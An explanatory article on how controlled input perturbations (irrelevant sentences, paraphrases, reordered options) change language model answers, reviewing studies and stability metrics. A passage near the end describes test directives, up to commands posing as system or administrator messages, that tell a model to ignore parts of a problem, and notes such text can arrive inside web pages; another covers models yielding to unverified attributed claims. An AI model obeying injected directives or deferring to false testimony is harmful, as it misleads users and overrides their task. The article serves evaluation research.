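# Controlled input perturbations: diagnosing and repairing unstable answers from language models

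## Why the same question can get different answers

A large language model is a program that answers questions by continuing the text it is given. Rewording a question, reordering its answer options or placing unrelated text beside it can each change the model's answer, even when the correct answer stays the same. A deliberate change to the input is called a perturbation. Researchers use perturbations to find out how far they can trust an answer and, in some cases, to get a better one.

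Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem can change a model's answer. Suppose someone flips a fair coin twelve times, and the first two flips come up heads. What is the chance of at least ten heads in all? At least eight of the remaining ten flips must be heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 cases, or 7/128. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered this correctly. When the researchers added "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to the end of the problem, the model answered 7/32, which is four times too high.

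Such a change of answer between two versions of one question is called a flip. Rajeev and colleagues found this one through an automated search that made up to twenty attempts per problem to find added text that would make DeepSeek V3 fail. The search succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that the model had first answered correctly. The coin problem therefore shows that an irrelevant sentence can accompany a flip, but we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary stray sentence would.

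### From probabilities to a score

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If a token's score is z, its probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Near temperature 0 the software almost always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different draw early in a calculation can change the rest of it.

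Added text can shift these scores without changing the visible answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied small open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B, using the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as one example. Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, while putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin" there raised it by 4.8. At temperature 1, a drop of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any alternative whose score is unchanged to about a third of their previous value. If "Berlin" started with a probability of 90% and no other score changed, its odds would fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and its probability to 75%. Greedy decoding would still print "Berlin" every time, but sampling would go wrong one time in four instead of one time in ten.

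Researchers measure this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. Matching is harder when the model writes a paragraph instead of picking a letter. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) used a second model to extract the final answer from each response. One of its multiple-choice items was "Compute 22 / 2 + 9". OpenAI's gpt-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, first answered 19, then reached 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option. When a long block of made-up words came before the question, the model again started with 19 but did not change its answer. Against the key, the first response is right and the second is wrong, though in both cases the model was plainly close to giving the other answer.

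Accuracy averages many such outcomes, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right before a perturbation and a different set of 80 right after it has the same accuracy both times. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2026. The made-up words changed gpt-5.5's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but its success rate on some individual questions rose or fell much more.

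### Three reasons for a changed answer

Sampling alone can change an answer. If a model has a 75% chance of saying "Berlin", asking the same question twice will often produce two different replies. Comparing one answer before a change with one answer after it, as in the coin problem, therefore cannot show whether the added sentence or chance caused the difference. Asking each version many times can separate the two. Rajeev and colleagues repeatedly asked DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, the same questions and found that it erred by chance 1.5% of the time. They then tested three added sentences, which multiplied that rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the paper lists these results in the order in which it introduces the sentences, the factor of 1.0 belongs to the cat trivia. That would mean the trivia had no effect on DeepSeek R1 beyond ordinary sampling, although the abstract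 says the same sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The apparent instability that sampling produces by itself is called the noise floor, and evidence that a perturbation has an effect must show more instability than that.

An answer may also change because the input changed in a way that should not matter. The coin problem has the same solution with or without the cats, with its sentences reworded, or with "12" spelled out. Such a change is a controlled perturbation when a researcher knows its kind and size, has made sure that the correct answer stays the same, and compares the model's answer with its answer to the original question. Checking that the correct answer is unchanged takes work. When people reviewed the altered problems that DeepSeek R1 had got wrong in the search, only 60% still meant the same as the originals.

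Other changes to a question should change the answer. With eleven flips instead of twelve, the correct answer becomes 5/256, and a model that still answered 7/128 would be consistent but wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) includes both kinds of change in one test suite. Six families of changes, including paraphrase, typing errors and irrelevant context, don't affect the answer to a school arithmetic problem. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for instance by giving it an impossible premise, so the model should object. All four models in the study (o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini) did poorly on impossible premises and tended to compute a number anyway. A good model must therefore keep its answer under some edits and change it under others, and a test that rewards only unchanged answers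 would give full marks to a program that gives the same reply to every question.

### How researchers came to test for this

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested systems that predate today's chatbots and answered questions by copying a phrase from a passage. The passages were Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. They first altered the question, so "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. A rule supplied a fake answer, "Central Park", and other rules combined it with the altered question to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers fixed the grammar, and others removed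 any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. The remaining sentences are distractors, meaning added text that leaves the correct answer unchanged but may mislead.

Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 100 of word overlap with the correct answer) of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. The lower score is a worst case, because the procedure tried several approved sentences on each system and kept the most damaging one. With one approved sentence picked at random, the average is about 47, still about 28 points below the original average. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence, so the altered passages remained readable. In 96.6% of the new errors, the four systems that Jia and Liang examined most closely answered with a phrase from the added sentence.

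Jia and Liang distinguished oversensitive systems, which react to differences that don't affect meaning, from overstable systems, which miss differences that do. Later work sometimes blurs this distinction. They classified their own results as overstability because the systems treated a sentence about NBC as though it were about ABC. Although the answer changed when it should have stayed the same, they proposed that the cause was a failure to notice that the words had changed.

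*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method called CheckList, modelled on software testing. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the prediction. A directional test changes it in a way that should push the prediction one way, or at least not the other. In tests of whether systems could classify airline tweets as positive or negative, an invariance failure meant that the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Swapping one place name for another caused Google's commercial system to fail in 20.8% of cases, and adding random web addresses and user handles caused Amazon's to fail in 24.8%. The directional test added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets, and Google's system then rated 34.6% of them noticeably more positive. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, a version of BERT-large,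 a widely used language model of the time, failed 9.8% of invariance tests that added an irrelevant sentence and 11.6% of those that put a typing error in the question.

These tests compare a system's predictions with one another, so they need no answer key and are easy to run on unlabelled text. For the same reason, a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer each time.

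Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the method to models that write out their reasoning. They took 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, each solvable by at least one of their prompting methods, and created variants of each by adding a single irrelevant sentence. They used templates to vary whether the sentence stayed on topic, mentioned a character from the problem, and contained a number similar in size to the others. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and they used a sample of 4,000 in their experiments.

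In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap for $8 every two months and wants to know how much she will spend in a year. The correct answer is $48. An added sentence, which doesn't affect the answer, says that her neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With that sentence included, OpenAI's Codex answered $96 when prompted to reason step by step. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions first, it mistook the ten months for how long a bar of soap lasts and answered $960.

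With the step-by-step prompt, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Both figures come from greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain the gap, although choosing problems that some method had already solved slightly inflates the first figure. Accuracy was lower with on-topic added sentences (63.1%) than with off-topic ones (80.7%). Shi and colleagues also found that Codex solved 6% of the 100 problems under every added sentence in the sample. This is a harsh standard because each problem came in about forty versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it on only about 13% of problems. The figure is useful for comparing methods on the same set of versions, but it depends on how many versions there are.

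In the same paper, telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Including an irrelevant sentence in the worked example at the top of the prompt gave 76.8%. The most effective remedy was self-consistency, which asks the identical question several times and takes the most common answer. With twenty samples, it raised accuracy to 88.1%.

Voting probably works here for the same reason as in the Berlin arithmetic. If an added sentence lowers the probability of the right answer but leaves it the most likely one, a vote over enough samples will recover it. If the sentence has made a wrong answer the most likely, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. Both cases occurred in the study. The right answer appeared among the twenty samples for 99.7% of the altered problems, but on more than one problem in ten the vote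 chose a wrong answer even though Codex had produced the right one at least once. The best combination in the study, voting plus the prompt that splits problems up, gave the right answer under every added sentence for only 45% of the problems.

### Diagnosis and repair

Most of this history is diagnosis, in which a researcher perturbs a question to expose a fault and reports how bad it is. Repair uses perturbations to make answers more accurate, or to make confidence in them better match how often they are right. When a perturbation changes the answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the change alone repairs nothing because it doesn't show which. Self-consistency is the baseline for repair because it improves accuracy a good deal without perturbing the question. A method that asks twenty different versions of a question has to do better than asking one version twenty times.

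A repair can act on the answer, for example by collecting replies to several versions of the question and voting among them, or it can leave the answer alone and correct the confidence attached to it. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) corrects the confidence. It compares a model's outputs under the original prompt with its outputs under altered contexts that do not change the meaning of the task, and turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less change. A user could then double-check the low-scoring answers, provided that answers that shift are in fact wrong more often.

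Another kind of repair changes the model. Kukreja and colleagues used pairs of clean and perturbed prompts to locate about ten attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Blocking those heads' access to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to it, on average over four tasks. Training is a more common way to change the model. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on arithmetic problems with strong distractors and report better results even on problems outside the range of the training set.

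Jia and Liang's early attempt at training shows why that last condition matters. They retrained a reading system, BiDAF, on passages with distractors, and its score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. Then they moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen before.

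## What counts as a controlled perturbation

An edit that changes a model's answer may have exposed a fault in the model, or it may have changed the question. To rule out a changed question, a controlled perturbation must keep the same correct answer, make a change of known kind and size, and be compared with the original question under the same settings.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this ideal. It pairs 677 arithmetic problems from GSM8K with altered copies. In 341 pairs the characters get new names, and in 336 the numbers appear in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The researchers discarded any pair that the edit made ambiguous. They gave each model both versions of each problem with the same prompt and greedy decoding.

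Some researchers use the term more broadly. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tests whether models can judge numerical claims against evidence. Its "controlled perturbations" include edits that reverse the correct verdict, so a model that was right before such an edit should change its answer.

It can be hard to know exactly what an edit has changed. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. New numbers change the correct answer, so only the name changes are controlled perturbations in the strict sense, but the solution steps stay the same in every version. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems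 were in the models' training data and that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions also contain larger numbers than the originals. They re-tested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the other four prompt formats they tried. The larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases.

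Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection. They report that Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, so arithmetic errors do not explain most of this model's eight-point drop. Larger numbers could still make it harder for a model to choose the right steps.

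The unperturbed condition can also be a weak point. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so part of the drop may come from which 100 questions were in the baseline. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under some critics' statistical assumptions. They reply that those assumptions treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, whereas someone who understands a school arithmetic problem would solve it every time, whatever the characters' names. The measured drop is still uncertain, even if this is a reasonable standard for a perfect reasoner.

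### Five classes of context

Many perturbations add text without changing the question. Kukreja and colleagues sort such text into five classes and illustrate each with their unfinished sentence about Germany's capital. The last column of the table converts each change in score into odds, assuming all other tokens' scores stay the same.

| Class | Text placed before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" | Odds of "Berlin" multiplied by |
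|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | about 120 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 6 |
| Irrelevant | Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The correct answer is Berlin in every row, but a changed answer would mean different things in different rows. Golden context states the answer, so a model that switches from Munich to Berlin has only used it. Counterfactual context is also evidence, although it is false. The related sentence has no information about Germany, but it works as an example of the task and makes the right answer more likely. Only irrelevant and random text give a model no reason to change its answer. So for every flip to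 count as a fault, the correct answer must stay the same and the added text must carry no evidence.

Kukreja and colleagues define irrelevant context as a coherent statement that shares no entity, relation or topic with the question. When they added whole paragraphs, they filtered out any that overlapped with the subject or the answer in wording or meaning. Some text that other researchers use fits none of the five classes, although Kukreja and colleagues present them as covering every possible context. For example, *Is This Your Final Answer?* puts "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. This sentence is on topic, so it isn't irrelevant by their definition, but it doesn't help answer the question.

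### Checking that the answer survives

The safest edits, such as layout changes, cannot affect the meaning, but any rewording might. *perturber* (2026) changes only the wording of multiple-choice questions and keeps the options and answer key byte-for-byte identical. It then uses Llama-3.3-70B, which is not one of the models it tests, to rate whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing. Other researchers pay people to check, as Jia and Liang did with their distractors.

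Added text can also fail as a controlled perturbation by helping the model solve the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from eleven datasets and added random documents, unrelated chat histories or distractors written for the question. They filtered out distractors that might help in this way, which removed 2.7% of the data and left 2,766 examples for each condition, including the condition with no distractor.

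*Is This Your Final Answer?* tests whether its perturbations are neutral by measuring their effect on accuracy. The researchers took high-school statistics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to its perturbed versions from each of 26 models. They subtracted the number of correct answers to the original from the number of correct answers to the perturbed versions. The differences would tend to be positive if the added sentences leaked answers and negative if they misled the models. For all 26 models, the differences centred near zero.

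This is good evidence against a general bias, but weaker evidence about any single sentence. If half the sentences gave hints and half misled, the average would also be near zero, so *Is This Your Final Answer?* calls its sentences only approximately neutral. The check covers one of the paper's six benchmarks. Accuracy is also only an indirect test of whether a sentence contains evidence about the answer. A fall in accuracy would have been hard to interpret, because irrelevant text can lower accuracy too, as Shi and colleagues found with arithmetic problems.

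A separate check tested whether the added sentences stayed on topic. The model Qwen3-8B received each one without its question and assigned it to one of six broad domains, such as arithmetic or code. Its answer matched the intended domain about 96% of the time.

### Golsefid's graded tests

Golsefid combines several of these checks in one test suite and also grades the size of each edit. A language model wrote altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in the six answer-preserving families and the unanswerable one, with five levels in each family.

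Each candidate had to pass several checks. An automatic check confirmed that the quantities needed for the answer were still there. For four families, a model then judged entailment, meaning whether the original text must be true if the altered text is. Entailment alone is not enough, because "Ana buys three pens and loses one" entails "Ana buys three pens" but leaves Ana with fewer pens. A second check therefore used a language model to judge whether the meaning had survived or, where the edit added text, whether the addition was irrelevant or inessential. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Golsefid did not compare the judges' decisions with human judgments and lists this as a limitation.

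A model asked for a drastic paraphrase may produce a mild one, so Golsefid assigns most tests to a level by the measured change in the text rather than the intended level. The measure is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters in the original and altered texts and T is their combined length. It is easy to reproduce, but it measures how much the text has changed, not how much harder the problem has become. Adding a passage as long as the problem itself scores one third, while deleting the word "not" scores almost zero even though it can reverse the meaning.

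Golsefid summarises the results with two further measures. Stability is accuracy with more weight on larger edits. It is calculated by adding up the change scores of the correctly answered tests and dividing by the total for all tests. Because it compares each answer with the answer key, a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version would score zero. The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which accuracy in a family drops below 80% of the model's accuracy on unperturbed problems. gpt-4o-mini solved 89.3% of the unperturbed problems, so its threshold is 71.4%.

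| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy without perturbation* | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| On-topic padding | none | none | level 3 | none |
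| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

The two stronger models never collapsed when only the wording, layout or surrounding text changed. Of the two weaker models, gpt-4o-mini collapsed when the problem came with extra text, and phi4-mini collapsed when the problem contained typing errors. The exact levels are less certain because each family has on average only about 80 to 160 tests per level, so a model near its threshold could collapse one level earlier or later on another set of problems.

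Golsefid also plots accuracy by level with all families combined. Accuracy falls gently up to level 4 and steeply at level 5. For o4-mini, it drops from 98% without perturbation to 65% at level 5, and for gemini-2.5-flash from 94% to 46%. The steep fall comes largely from the unanswerable family, where the levels are five different kinds of question, so it doesn't show that the largest edits break the models. Level 5 in that family consists of impossible premises. The three commercial models recognised only 7–8% of these and phi4-mini 47%, while all four recognised 92–95% of questions that lacked essential information.

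### Disputed cases

The simplest case is a paraphrase that alters the meaning. If the correct answer has changed, a changed reply is not an error, but an unchanged one may be. Language models can easily make this kind of change when they paraphrase. *Is This Your Final Answer?* warns that a paraphrase can keep nearly all the words of a question and still swap who did what to whom. People often reword questions carelessly and expect the same answer, so *perturber* restricts its edits to ones that a user could make by accident. Recovering the intended question from a clumsy version is a useful skill, but testing it requires an independent record of what the writer intended. Without that record, a researcher cannot tell whether the model misread the question or the paraphrase was wrong.

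The most contested case is GSM-NoOp, a set of problems to which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

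Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model in the study. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% on the same templates without the clause to 63.1% with it, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. The drop of "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract matches a comparison with the original GSM8K problems. The proper unperturbed condition is the templates without the clause, and against those Phi-3-mini's drop is 63 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

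The opposing view is that a careful reader might use the clause too. People normally assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, so a reader may take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original NoOp problems had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the added clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from no loss. Newer models alone don't explain the difference, because GPT-4o was in the original study too.

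This result makes it hard to read the large NoOp drops as pure failures of reasoning, but it does not rule out some failures of reasoning. With 117 problems, the study could easily miss a loss of a few points. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The two agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the drop disappeared under both audits. More importantly, the auditors are language models. If a clause tends to mislead language models, an auditor is likely to call it relevant and remove it, even when a careful person would see that it has no effect.

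An experiment in the original paper also counts against the charitable reading. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause. A model that was merely unsure about the convention could have learned it from these examples. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But both are small models from 2024, and stronger ones might have picked up the pattern.

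Whether a changed answer is the model's error depends on the added clause. In another NoOp problem, Liam buys supplies at stated current prices, and the added clause mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview applied the discount and answered $261.90. This is the model's error, because the question asks what Liam should pay now. In one clause that *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* removed, three of a basketball player's baskets are later reviewed and counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A model that adjusts the score for this is right, and the answer key is wrong. The kiwi problem falls between these cases, but 190 is the better answer because small kiwis are still kiwis.

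Now suppose the added text is "Wikipedia claims the answer is X", and X is wrong. The correct answer has not changed, but the sentence is testimony, which a reasonable person might take into account. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, a model gives A a probability of 70%, and a source that is right nine times out of ten names B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B go from 7:3 to (0.7 × 0.1):(0.3 × 0.9), or 7:27, so the model should switch to B, with a probability of about 79%. If it had started at 99% for A, it should have kept A, at about 92%. The model is at fault if it gives the source more or less weight than it deserves, whether or not its answer changes.

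*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this standard in one of its prompts, which tells the model to treat its first answer as a prior belief and to revise it more when the source is more reliable. Models already do something similar without being told. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied only who endorsed that answer. Models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user's own opinion, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. This fits the idea that models treat claims as evidence, but it does not show that they give those claims the right weight.

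There is also a strong case for discounting unverified attributions heavily. Anyone can type "Wikipedia claims", and a model that cannot look up the page cannot check the attribution. If the model would have answered correctly without the false claim, the claim has left the user worse off. On this view, a model that gives up a well-supported answer because of an unverified attribution is too easy to manipulate. However, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in to users can also make it worse at accepting good evidence. Because false testimony is relevant to the question, it is a poor test of whether a model ignores irrelevant text. Researchers can reasonably use it to test how a model weighs sources, provided that they also include true claims and vary the sources' reliability.

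A prompt can also mention a source without a claim. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) lists phrasings such as "Wikipedia claims it's" and "Online says it's", which the model must complete with an answer. Accuracy was 57.5% with the first and 66.0% with the second. Neither phrase contains evidence for any answer, so a flip does count against the model here, once the researcher has allowed for random sampling.

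The last disputed case is an instruction that contradicts the task. Golsefid's suite adds a directive to an otherwise unchanged problem. Its five levels range from a mild suggestion, through a hint to use the wrong operation and an explicit "ignore", to commands presented as coming from the system or an administrator. Golsefid counts any departure from the original answer as an error, and by that standard all four models collapsed at some level.

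This seems right for the milder levels. A model can check an arithmetic hint by doing the arithmetic, so a wrong hint should not change the result. The stronger levels are more doubtful. If a user sets a problem and then tells the model to disregard part of it, a model that complies is following the user's latest instruction, and the original answer is no longer clearly correct. The opposing view is that such text often reaches a model from someone else, for instance inside a web page it has been asked to summarise, and that a model which obeys it is unsafe to use. Both views can be right, depending on who wrote the instruction and whether that person has the authority to change the task. A test that puts the problem and the directive in a single message gives the model no reliable way to tell which case applies. For a flip to count as a clear fault, the researcher would have to mark where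 the directive came from or state in advance which instructions take priority.

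## How instability is measured

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without an edit that should not change the answer misses some instability, because answers that flip from right to wrong cancel out those that flip from wrong to right.

Gains often come close to matching losses because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. This offsets the harm expected from random changes on a four-option question, which has three wrong answers and one right one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) gave this explanation in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed models, in which engineers store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. The same reasoning applies when the disturbance is in the prompt. On the MMLU benchmark, the gap in probability between Llama2-70b's first and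 second choices averaged 0.758 when the first choice was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, and a small disturbance can more easily swap two choices that are close together. One kind of compression changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model with those rates starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. It changes 3 of the right answers and about 5 of the wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers become correct, accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, although about 8 answers in 100 have changed. This example assumes half, rather than the one in three expected by chance, because a model's second choice is often a good one.

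Harmless edits to a prompt can also change individual results while barely changing the average score. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested models on 150 tasks that require calling the right software function with the right inputs. The small model llama-3.1-8b-instant scored 72.7% when neutral labels surrounded the request and 72.1% when a closing sentence told it to reply with a function call. The researchers ran each wording five times per task, giving 750 matched pairs of results. The published spread of the paired differences implies that 26 pairs differed in correctness, of which 15 were correct only with the labels and 11 only with the closing sentence. Sampling explains little of this, since the result varied on only one of the 150 tasks when the researchers ran an unchanged prompt ten times at temperature 0.

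### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of questions on which something changes between two versions, but researchers differ on what has to change. A flip in correctness is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. A flip in the answer also includes a move from one wrong answer to another. If the correct option is A and the model moves from B to C, only its answer has flipped. Dutta and colleagues count only flips in correctness in their main results. Including moves between wrong answers would raise their counts by 19% on the HellaSwag benchmark and by 43% on MMLU, so two papers can report quite different flip rates for the same behaviour.

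Counting how often a perturbation changes whether the answer is correct shows how instability affects accuracy, but it requires an answer key. A count of all changes in the answer doesn't need a key, and it also detects when a model is guessing among wrong options. Such changes are harder to count when the model writes its answer freely, because two replies rarely match word for word even when they mean the same thing.

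When a question has more than two versions, a researcher also has to decide how many changes of answer count as a flip. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates the options of a multiple-choice question until each has appeared once in every position, and counts the question as flipped if the model's choice changes at least once. It compares the text of the chosen options rather than their letters, because a model that always replies "A" has picked a different answer each time.

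Accuracy under any two rotations cannot differ by more than this flip rate, because a question that never flips is either right under every rotation or wrong under every rotation. Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Every flipped question produces at least one wrong answer, so with K rotations and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate cannot exceed K × (1 − A). For example, a model that is right 95% of the time over four rotations can flip on at most 20% of questions. Strong models therefore appear steady partly because they are simply more accurate.

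*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) likewise counts a question as unstable if even one reordering changes the answer. This rule gets stricter as the number of versions grows, as does the count of problems that Codex solved under every added sentence. If each new order had an independent 2% chance of changing the original answer, the flip rate would be 2% with one new order and 37% with all 23 other orders of four options. Flip rates are therefore comparable only between studies that tried the same number of versions.

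### Instability and worst-tail degradation

A flip rate based on one answer per version treats a model that always answers correctly like one that happened to do so this time. Zhang and colleagues start instead from the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Call this probability s(i,0) for question i without added text and s(i,j) for the same question with added text number j. With M added texts, the change for question i is

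Δ(i) = [s(i,1) + … + s(i,M)] / M − s(i,0)

A negative value means that the added text hurt. Over N questions, their measure called Instability (INS) is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

INS = [|Δ(1)| + … + |Δ(N)|] / N

Worst-tail Degradation (WTD) is the average fall in accuracy among the questions that the added text hurt most. It is calculated by ranking the questions from the largest fall to the largest gain, taking the first K%, averaging their Δ values and reversing the sign. K is set to 10.

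Four questions are enough to show how the measures differ.

| Question | Chance of a correct answer without added text | With added text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Accuracy is 60% in both conditions, so the mean change is 0. INS is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. The worst quarter is question 1 alone, so WTD for that quarter is 0.4.

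INS counts an improvement as instability, which makes sense if the added text contains nothing that could help. WTD is the better measure of harm. Both should be interpreted alongside the model's starting accuracy, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little accuracy to lose and will look stable. Neither measure counts a change from one wrong answer to another.

INS can also miss effects that depend on the particular text, because the formula averages over the added texts before it takes the size of the change. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and one text raises this to 100% while another lowers it to 0%, the average change is zero and the question counts as perfectly stable.

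### The noise floor

Nobody can directly observe these probabilities for a model available only through a company's interface, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them. They asked each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of ten added texts, which gave 20 answers per condition.

Accuracy measured from 20 answers varies considerably by chance. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 0.13 on average, even when the added text has no effect. For a question it gets right 90% of the time, they will differ by about 0.07. These chance differences cancel in an ordinary average over many questions, but they add up in INS because it ignores their direction. Chance affects WTD even more, because many of the largest measured falls are due to chance alone. Sampling four times as many answers would halve the 0.13,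 and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 3,200 answers per condition.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap. For each question, they draw at random from the 20 answers given without added text, returning each answer to the pool before the next draw. One set of draws stands in for the original condition, and ten more stand in for the ten added texts. All the sets come from the same pool, so any difference between them is due to chance. They calculate INS and WTD from these sets, repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times, and subtract the average results from the measured values.

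For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about half of the measured INS and WTD was noise. The measured INS was 4.6 percentage points and the noise floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4. The measured WTD was 20.6 points and the floor was 10.6, which leaves 10.0.

Subtracting the floor can also remove part of a real effect. In the four-question example, with 20 answers per condition, questions 3 and 4 would each appear to change by about 0.1 through chance. The real changes in questions 1 and 2 are so large that chance would almost never reverse their direction, so their average measured size would stay close to 0.4. The measured INS would be about 0.25. Subtracting the noise floor of about 0.10 would give a corrected value of 0.15, but the true value is 0.20. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the method a noise-floor correction, not an unbiased estimate of the effect. The true INS will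 usually lie between the raw and corrected figures.

A smaller error in the other direction makes the floor slightly too low. A model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly will give 20 right answers out of 20 more than half the time. The bootstrap then resamples only right answers, so it estimates no noise for that question.

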